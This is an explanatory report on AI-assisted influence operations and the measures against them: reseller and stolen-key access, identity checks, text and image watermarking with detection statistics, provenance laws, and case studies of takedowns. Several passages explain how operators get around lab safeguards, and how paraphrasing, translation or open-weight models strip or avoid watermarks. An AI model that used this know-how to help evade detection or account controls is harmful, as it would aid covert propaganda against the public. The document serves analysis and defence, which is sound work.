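An AI lab has far more money than most influence operators and gains far more from each exchange, but smaller customers don't have to build their own networks, because resellers spread the cost among many buyers. A group running fake dating apps used Chinese resellers to send about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Some of the influence operators in Anthropic's September report also used outside services to mask their internet addresses.

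Buying access from a reseller is also risky. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details of anyone who signed up. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. An operator who pastes a campaign plan into such a service could expose it to strangers, and that risk might worry an intelligence agency more than the price.

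Instead of buying accounts, some attackers steal an API key, the secret code that lets a customer's software use a model. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Stricter checks at sign-up can't stop this, because the key's rightful owner pays the bill and has already passed any identity check.

Better control of API keys can help. DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here* describes how Google is replacing keys that don't identify the caller with keys tied to a service account. The Gemini API was due to reject old, unrestricted keys from 19 June 2026. Anthropic doesn't describe any of the nine influence cases in its report as depending on a stolen key, so key controls may matter more for hacking than for propaganda.

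### Identity documents

A company can make it much harder to collect many accounts by asking users for a passport or driving licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this for some users, but not for everyone.

OpenAI's identity checks began with developers. When the company announced them in April 2025, one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

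The identity checks apply to certain models and products. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization verified but require a verification*, a user quotes an error message stating that access to the image model gpt-image-1 requires verification. Customers who fail the check keep whatever access they already had, and older or smaller models can already write and translate posts well enough for influence work, so the check is a weak barrier to it.

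OpenAI occasionally asks ChatGPT users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible for the service (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*). Users in some countries must also prove their age (*Why am I being asked to verify my age?*), but an adult propagandist would pass that check.

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* requires the original document, not a scan, and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. A company spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse.

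SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a related change that took effect on 8 July. It applies to users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. The Bangladeshi operator's program used the API, so a check on those plans might not have applied to him.

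Google's rules cover Google accounts in general, not Gemini models specifically. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists several ways to unlock features that are prone to abuse, including a text message, a selfie video, a government document or a recommendation from another account holder. To stop people returning after a ban, Google also uses the selfie and the document to check whether the same person has broken its rules with another account. If so, that person must win an appeal before using the new one.

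| Company | Who has to show identification | What the company may ask for | Limit on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API customers who want certain models or products, and occasionally other users | Government document, selfie, business records | One account or organisation per person |
| Anthropic | Users of certain capabilities and users with suspicious activity | Government document, live selfie, business registration | None stated |
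| Google | Users of features prone to abuse | Text message, device check, selfie video, government document or recommendation | Cap on accounts per phone number, and a check for past violations |

None of the three companies appears to have published evidence that these checks stopped an influence operation. The best available hint is discouraging, because Alibaba's distillation campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, ran between May and July 2026, after the identity checks had begun and after Anthropic had tightened verification for schools, start-ups and security researchers. But the checks were selective and may not have covered the accounts Alibaba used, so the campaign is weak evidence of what a universal check would do.

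The cost formula suggests that identity checks and rate limits work much better together. LKM needed only one account, so an identity check alone would have required one person's passport and cost it almost nothing. Operators can get around a rate limit alone by opening extra accounts for about $20 each. If an operator also had to pay someone $100 to lend their identity, each API account would cost $120. A limit of four drafts a day would then force LKM to open 17 accounts for $2,040, about what it would pay to move to an open-weight model. That is still a very low limit, but without the identity check, even a limit of one draft a day would not have raised the cost that far.

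The effect would vary with the type of operator:

- A lone operator has one identity and would have to borrow the rest from friends or strangers, any of whom could talk.
- An influence-for-hire firm can pass a business check honestly. LKM is a real advertising agency and BBS Bilisim a real technology company, so the check would have told Anthropic who they were without keeping them out. It would also have made it easier to keep them out after a ban.
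- A state body can use its own staff. The Chinese police-linked unit had hundreds of people, and losing one identity with each ban would take a long time to exhaust them. Some governments can also issue genuine documents in false names.

### Anonymity for dissidents and journalists

An Iranian dissident who wants to use Claude needs a VPN and a foreign phone number, just as the Iranian propagandists did. Stricter checks make access more expensive for both, but the dissident has less money than propagandists funded by a ministry. The dissident could also face prison if the authorities find out. Dissidents with the equipment and skill could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers.

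Identity checks create a record that someone else might obtain. Persona, an outside company, collects and stores the documents and selfies for Anthropic, whose staff can view them when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic promises not to use them for training or marketing, but it will disclose them in response to valid legal demands. A journalist protecting a source has to consider which courts could demand the records and whether someone might steal them.

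ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to the way ID checks concentrate sensitive data. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* makes a similar point about age checks. Official documents are more reliable than a ticked box, but they give the platform a lot of personal information.

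Phone checks carry a similar danger. The photo-identification rules that make SIM cards expensive in Japan and Australia also link each number to a named person. A repressive government's security services may be able to use that link. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant to the security authorities in Mali who used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people.

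AI has also made exposure more dangerous, because governments can investigate more people at once. According to Axios, a single Chinese religious affairs intelligence office has replaced many teams of analysts and uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Iranian users built a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. A name leaked from a verification database is more likely to attract attention when checking it takes minutes.

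In the earlier example of a million accounts, 100 of them run by operators, checking everyone's identity would require 999,900 innocent people to show documents. If the company checked only users who showed two independent signs of influence work, it would reach 81 operators and about 100 innocent people. Anthropic's selective approach is closer to the second option, and on these numbers it would miss relatively few operators.

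Dissidents and journalists would be overrepresented among the 100, though, because they share many of the habits that make an account look suspicious. A company could accept from them a recommendation by a newspaper or human rights group instead of a passport. Google already lets one account holder vouch for another and may restrict both if the newcomer breaks the rules. A similar rule would give the organisation a reason to choose carefully whom it recommends. But the recommendation would also leave a record connecting the dissident to the organisation, which a hostile government may be looking for.

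## Watermarks and provenance labels

Watermarks and provenance metadata are meant to let other people recognise a model's output later, when it appears under a false name. Unlike bans and identity checks, which apply to an operator's account, they apply to the content itself and don't stop anyone from generating text or pictures.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do equally well. A watermark uses a secret key to tilt those choices. The best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and has four steps:

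1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next.
2. A program combines the previous token with the key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of each green token.
4. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores, so green tokens come up more often.

The lists change at every step, so a reader can't spot the pattern by looking for overused words. When only one token makes sense, the bonus rarely changes which token the model picks. For example, the model will write "Obama" after "Barack" whichever list "Obama" is on.

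A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. It then calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three out of 100,000 unmarked texts. The true error rate is somewhat higher because the z-score is an approximation, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

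In their test, half the vocabulary was green, and watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, or about 80 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for a short post and a long article, assuming four tokens for every three words. The last column assumes a weaker watermark that makes only 60 per cent of tokens green.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | z if 80% are green | z if 60% are green |
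|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-word post | 53 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 800-word article | 1,067 | 533.5 | 19.6 | 6.5 |

For the post with the strong mark, z is (42 − 26.5) / 3.64 = 4.3. With one green token fewer, z would be 3.98 and the detector would miss the post. The article easily exceeds the threshold even with the weak mark, because z grows with the square root of the length. A text with 60 per cent green tokens needs about 300 words to reach the threshold, far more than most social media comments contain.

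A platform could lower the threshold to catch more short posts, but it would also wrongly flag more human-written ones. Out of a million human-written posts, a threshold of 4 would flag about 30, while a threshold with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 10,000.

### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, which replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the program draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with repeats, from the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a secret score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the program pairs the remaining candidates and keeps the one with the higher score for that round from each pair, breaking ties at random. The winner of the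 last round becomes the next token.

The detector recalculates the secret scores and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) turns this average into a z-score like the one above, so text length matters in the same way.

In its standard setting, SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, because the secret scores favour different tokens each time. Google compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by at most 0.02 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In a separate speed test, the watermark increased the time to generate each token by 0.57 per cent.

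Independent results are similar for prose. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. On programming problems, it made no measurable difference to one model and lowered the other's success rate by 3.1 percentage points. So a watermark reduces quality very little for honest users, which is unusual among the safeguards on consumer models.

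### Marks on images and files

An image watermark slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can recognise. SynthID also has versions for images, video and audio. Designers try to make image watermarks survive the cropping, resizing and compression that come with sharing, but the watermarks are less secure against someone who tries to remove them. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked several image watermarks and reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant one to 43 per cent.

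The main standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. The software that creates a picture attaches a record of how it was made and a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody changes the picture afterwards, it no longer matches the fingerprint.

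A C2PA record is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old record. Ampere's *Claude AI Watermark Explained*, citing Anthropic's guidance, notes that converting or re-saving a file can also strip the metadata. A missing record therefore proves nothing, especially since many genuine photographs never had one. Watermarks in the pixels hold less information but remain when the metadata is gone, so a company has good reason to use both.

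### The marking laws

Most of the recent change comes from the European Union, where Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed earlier that year, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August. Those that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

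By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral among the signatories. The code calls for several layers of marking, one of which can be a watermark.

| Product | Mark on text | Mark on images |
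|---|---|---|
| Claude | Version of SynthID-Text in models launched since 2 August 2026, with older models due to follow by 2 December | Claude had no image generator as of September 2026 |
| Gemini | SynthID-Text since 2024 | SynthID and C2PA metadata |
| ChatGPT | No watermark known as of September 2026 | SynthID and C2PA metadata |

Claude's watermark applies worldwide, and users can't switch it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents it as part of the company's commitments under the EU code. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its objections included how easily the mark could be removed, how many people a detector would wrongly flag at scale, and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing.

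The Act also requires publishers to disclose some AI-generated text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty covers only text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. LKM's articles would probably have needed a label if the duty had applied in 2025, because a program published them automatically. The Russian state-media desks had professional editors, so they could probably have claimed the exemption. A firm that invents its journalists is also unlikely to label their articles just because the law requires it.

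California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in the same week of August 2026. It requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment is due to extend the rules in January 2027 to large online platforms, which will have to show users any provenance data they find in a file.

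### How much editing a text watermark survives

Text watermarks survive light editing much better than a full rewrite. In an example by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way possible. The z-score is still about 6.3 because hundreds of untouched green tokens remain.

Paraphrasing or translating a passage replaces most of its tokens. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) measures how this affects watermark detection in passages of about 150 words. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite or translate the text and set each detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked English passages. DEW, the paper's own method, gives words with similar meanings similar scores. The table shows the share of watermarked passages that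 each detector caught.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

On translated text, the detectors for SynthID-Text and the green-list watermark did barely better than chance. DEW did much better, though a model acting as judge gave text watermarked with DEW lower ratings.

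Other tests found lower detection rates even before editing. At the same 1 per cent error rate, Nemecek and colleagues caught 39 per cent of SynthID-Text passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. Detection of watermarked code was close to chance. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports results in between, despite a much stricter limit of one false alarm in 1,000. With one small Llama model, the detector found 75 per cent of passages at 150 tokens and 94 per cent at 250.

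The kind of model probably explains much of the difference. Schäfer and colleagues used a model that freely continues web text, where many next words are plausible. Nemecek and colleagues used models trained to answer questions, whose text is more predictable and offers fewer word choices in which to embed a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models also tend to produce more predictable text. Claude and Gemini may therefore be closer to the lower figures, unless their developers use stronger settings or better detectors than the public ones. Neither company publishes enough information to tell.

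Small tests of whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court were even less encouraging. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) generated 30 texts with SynthID-Text. The detector recognised six and classed the other 24 as uncertain rather than unmarked. When another model paraphrased the texts that the detector had recognised, 58 of 59 versions lost the mark. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human-written texts. Newer designs have not solved the problem of paraphrasing, and none of the several watermarks compared in *VOW* (2026) stayed reliably detectable.

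Translation weakens watermarks as a safeguard against influence operations less than the table suggests, at least when the watermarked model does the translating. If an operator gives Claude a Russian article and asks for a Spanish one, Claude chooses every Spanish word, so the translation carries a new watermark. Translating Claude's text with another service removes the watermark.

### Why open-weight models escape

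Software adds a text watermark as it picks each token. An operator who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, so developers can add it to open-weight models, but nobody can force a propagandist to use it.

An operator could also use an open-weight model just to reword text from a closed one, which would have cost LKM a few hundred dollars. But a local model good enough to reword the articles could often write them from scratch. A text watermark is therefore more likely to catch operators who don't know about it or don't expect anyone to check.

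### What operators have done about it

Some operators already try to hide that they use AI. The trends in Anthropic's September report include requests to strip the marks of automated text and the removal of metadata and codenames from material before delivery. The Kenyan operator had Claude "humanize" batches of tweets he had already drafted. The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin gave their articles AI-generated presenters, styled to look like average Iranians, and concealed that the presenters were artificial.

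These efforts were mostly aimed at human readers. When an operator tells Claude to drop its usual formatting and sound more natural, Claude still chooses the new words, so the new version would also carry the watermark. The metadata that operators removed may have had nothing to do with AI. Ordinary document metadata can name the author or the organisation, which is a more pressing worry for a state official.

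No well-known takedown began with a watermark, and Anthropic credits none of its nine influence cases to one. Those cases aren't a fair test of Claude's watermark, because almost all of the text in them must have been unmarked. Anthropic had disrupted all nine operations by the end of August 2026, and only models launched from 2 August onwards carried the mark from the start.

A watermark would have worked particularly well on the articles from LKM's network, because nobody rewrote them before they went online. Even a fairly weak mark would have been detectable in many of them at the 500 to 800 words assumed earlier. Posts like the Kenyan operator's are too short to test one by one, but investigators could test them together. Fifty 40-word posts contain about 2,650 tokens. If 60 per cent were green, z would rise from 1.5 for a single post to 10.3 for the batch. It would still be 5.1 if people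 had written half the posts. Repeated phrases would weaken the result, because a careful detector counts each phrase only once.

Text watermarks are probably most useful against influence operations when investigators already suspect a group of accounts. The investigators could find out whether one company's model wrote the posts, then ask that company to look for the user. Identifying a model from unmarked text is much less certain. But investigators can't use the mark alone to decide which accounts to suspect. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person can carry the mark after Claude has edited it, so an honest campaigner who has Claude polish a post may also publish watermarked text.

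Investigators also need a detector. Google has no public tool for checking text from Gemini, and its SynthID Detector portal handles only images, video and audio. Anthropic has promised a public detection service for Claude. Each company has its own keys, so an investigator would have to check a suspicious text with each one.

A company could make its watermark far more useful by giving every customer a different key, so that investigators could trace marked text to an account. But separate keys would also expose a dissident who used Claude to write an anonymous pamphlet, because a government could demand the name behind the key. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders have no way to confirm this.

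### Labels on social media

Watermarking is more promising for images than for text. A short post may have too few words for a watermark to be detected, but a single picture has enough pixels to carry a strong one, and platforms can check uploads automatically. If the Bangladeshi operator's pictures came from Google or OpenAI, and the watermark survived conversion to video, Google could have recognised them on YouTube.

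Platforms have been slow to use the marks they receive. Meta and TikTok began labelling some AI-generated content in 2024, partly by reading the metadata in uploaded files. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* tested such systems by uploading a fake video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). Only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video was not real. The Californian rule for platforms is meant to fix this, although it can't help once the metadata is gone.

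Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false, and were less willing to share them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

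The two results are compatible because people judge a headline partly by how much they trust whoever reported it, but can weigh an argument without knowing who made it. A label might therefore do more damage to LKM's fake newsrooms than to the Kenyan operator's opinions about electricity prices. In both cases, readers would learn from the label that a machine had helped with the writing, but not who had paid for it.

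## Public takedown reports and shared indicators

A takedown report can identify who was behind a piece of content, which a watermark or label can't. Publishing one could slow an operation in three ways. Platforms and other labs can remove the operation's remaining accounts and websites, exposure can discredit a front organisation or an invented author, and the operators may become more careful and therefore slower.

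### What a report contains

OpenAI describes most influence operations under four headings. "Actor" covers where the users probably were and who they may have worked for. "Behavior" covers how they used ChatGPT and where the results appeared. "Completions" covers the arguments in the text, and "Impact" covers how many people saw it, usually with a Breakout rating. Anthropic gives much the same information and ends most cases with a list of indicators.

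The indicators depend on what the investigators found. Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites in LKM's network with their matching X accounts, and offered the full list separately. For the Malaysian platform, it listed domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. For the Bangladeshi operation, it described the automation scripts, one of which the operator named "fake_news_3.py", and the fixed format of their output.

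Some indicators are much easier to escape than others. Renaming a script takes seconds, and a new domain costs about $12 under the earlier assumption. But to escape the identifier for its shared deployment, LKM would have had to move every site it wanted to keep.

Labs also pass information privately to platforms, other labs and governments, so it is often hard to tell whether the public report contributed to a later removal.

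### What platforms and other labs do with indicators

Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing about African politics as part of an operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell". Some of the text appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Meta banned the Pages.

The operators lost little, since one Page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. OpenAI also found references to earlier Pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia. Those Pages were already gone, so the operators had probably replaced lost Pages before. A Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought an existing Page.

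Their longer articles did better. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta could not remove the articles because they were on other people's websites.

Reports can also help other labs. OpenAI used Anthropic's public report to recognise that "A2Z" had returned. Private tips can help too, as in the Kenyan case.

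But a platform can't safely remove everything that someone reports. The user linked to Chinese police described filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts taken down, some of them backed by AI-generated screenshots. Operators also claimed to have provoked one critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then reported his replies thousands of times. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. Platforms therefore have to check indicators before acting on them, which gives operators more time.

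### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI uncovered a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, in an investigation that began with a few AI-generated social media posts. The users behind the posts were very likely in Russia and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. They asked it for posts and comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and many of them promoted the institute's articles.

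According to OpenAI, none of those articles came from its models. The website listed an address in Israel and claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Besides copied scholarship, it published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia and hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", probably because a machine translation left the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages untranslated.

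One user also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels, including that one, and asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's own accounts had few. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

Exposure should hurt a think tank more than most fronts, because its reputation is its only real asset. The early results were mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the website was still online two days after OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI had pointed out that an article on migration carried the name of an Australian food scientist. The site's operators had since replaced her name with that of one of the article's real authors, so OpenAI's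 report had helped them correct a mistake.

The institute also said it was a genuine think tank. But journalists were now phoning the people it listed as its experts. One had not known that the site was using her name. Another, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no connection with the institute. Some others had died before it was founded.

This publicity could do the operation lasting damage, because it may now turn up when an editor or conference organiser looks up the institute. OpenAI saw signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, though it could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia. The ban did much less damage, since few people had read the posts that ChatGPT wrote.

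### "Dark Clark"

OpenAI's October 2026 report on "false front" operations includes the first influence operation the company has rated Category 5. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark", after an invented woman called Mia Clark. The operators were in Russia and targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work concerned domestic politics.

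The operators used the Clark persona to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know that they were working for Russians.

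The operators' most successful hoax began in May 2026 with an email that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers killed many Poles during the Second World War. According to the operators' own reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories about the events, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

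OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared, but the only evidence that schools took part is the operators' own claim. The politician's reaction may help explain the high rating, because Category 5 requires a prominent person to amplify the content. The scale rates an operation by the furthest point it reached, so one successful hoax can raise the rating of a campaign that otherwise went unnoticed.

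According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them creating campaign content. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that they also used it to fabricate supposed leaks and write scripts for audio clips. Some of this material appeared online, and some of the false claims drew fact-checks and official denials.

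The ban therefore removed little of the operation's capacity. An operator who loses ChatGPT can still email schools and write to the boss without it. The reports were far more valuable to investigators. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

They were also unreliable, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. This makes it harder to work out who the operators were. For example, they took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, the organisation behind the Central African radio operation. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming its work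 as their own.

If they did belong to Politology, earlier exposure had not stopped them. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published leaked documents about Politology's work in Africa and Latin America. The emails to schools in Lima came three months later.

OpenAI's report may do more damage because the centre depended on honest employees, who can now find out who paid them. Potential recruits can also look up the centre. Replacing trained researchers would take much longer than replacing fake accounts. However, readers in Peru and Poland waited about five months to learn who was behind the Bandera story, and many will never see the correction.

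### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation in the same report relied more heavily on ChatGPT. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to draft emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the same operation's social media comments, which drew little response, Category 2. Both used ChatGPT, but an outlet that accepts an article already has readers, while a new account has to attract them. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, although that doesn't show how many people read the planted articles.

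Good English probably mattered to this operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The ban removed that help, at least until the operators found another model or a skilled editor.

Losing the seven names could cost the operators more. The names averaged about 14 published articles each, built up over 15 months, and a new name would have none to show an editor. Politology's leaked documents give an average price of $583 for an article placed in African media. At that price, 100 placements would cost about $58,000, while paying people $15 each to write the articles would cost $1,500. The African price may not apply to these outlets, but it shows why a byline that editors trust can be worth more than the text.

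The operators lose that value only if editors find out and act. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NPR identified two, the British-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos told NPR that its community section is separate from its staff reporting, and a disclaimer on the site warns that staff do not review community posts before publication. Middle East Monitor did not respond. It is unclear whether either has withdrawn the articles.

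OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify which one. If a firm was responsible, it can still approach clients under the same name. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly named LKM and BBS Bilisim.

Influence operations can also invent new authors easily. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina*, a study with Code for Africa, found 44 Russian-linked ghost reporters and fake experts in African news outlets since 2021. An operation with that many names can lose one and keep publishing under the others.

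### Whether operators become more cautious

Operators change their habits, but it is hard to show that takedown reports are the reason. The best example is "Stop News", which largely gave up AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI wrote about them.

Operators in "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone", the campaign defending the alleged cult leader in Argentina, also tried to remove long dashes from their text. This garbled a sentence in one article that a Ghanaian website published. The operators were probably worried about editors and readers rather than OpenAI, which could see the original text.

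"Dark Clark" is evidence that publicity does not make operators careful. In February 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of how a Chinese user had exposed a large operation by asking ChatGPT to polish status reports. Yet the Russian operators were still using ChatGPT for reports to their superior after the hoax in May. They may not have read about the Chinese case, or they may have thought the convenience was worth the risk. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, which gave investigators another clue.

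If the operators had been more careful, they could have sent the same hoax emails but kept their reports out of ChatGPT. Perhaps nobody would then have connected the emails to Russia.

### How far the operations spread

The table lists 19 influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported between October 2025 and October 2026. Anvilogic (2025), a security company, gives the ratings for OpenAI's October 2025 cases, and PC Gamer quotes the rating for the Chinese campaign about American AI.

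| Operation | Lab and date of report | Main channels | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News" (Russia) | OpenAI, October 2025 | Fake news sites, YouTube, TikTok, X | 2 |
| "Nine—emdash Line" (China) | OpenAI, October 2025 | Social media accounts | 2 |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Facebook Pages, Argentine news sites | 4, low end |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Facebook Pages, African news sites | 4, low end |
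| "Fish Food" (Russia) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Telegram and X accounts, some very popular | 3, top end |
| "Cyber special operations" (China) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake accounts on many platforms | Not rated |
| Campaign about US data centres and AI (China) | OpenAI, June 2026 | Fake social media accounts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI, August 2026 | Fake think tank, Telegram channels | 3, low end |
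| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | OpenAI, October 2026 | News outlets, front research centre | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | OpenAI, October 2026 | Articles in real outlets, social media comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Central African radio operation (Russia) | Anthropic, September 2026 | FM radio, local news outlets | 4 |
| LKM's network (France) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fake news sites, X | 2 |
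| Malaysian election platform (Turkey) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fake X accounts, one fake news site | 2 |
| State-media desks (Russia) | Anthropic, September 2026 | State broadcasters and their channels | Not rated |
| Three propaganda institutions (Iran) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Iranian messaging apps and other platforms | 3 |
| Pro-Awami League stories (Bangladesh) | Anthropic, September 2026 | YouTube, Facebook, TikTok | 3 |
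| People's Mojahedin (Iranian exiles) | Anthropic, September 2026 | The group's own media, private Telegram chats | 2 |
| Political posts in batches of 50 (Kenya) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (UAE) | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 300 social media accounts | 3 |

If "Bogus Bylines" is rated by its articles, 12 of the 17 rated operations reached Category 3 or lower, and the other five all got material into real news outlets. OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. The pattern is partly a result of how the scale is defined, because Category 4 is reserved for content that mainstream media amplify. An unread article on a small news site can receive a higher rating than a video with tens of thousands of views.

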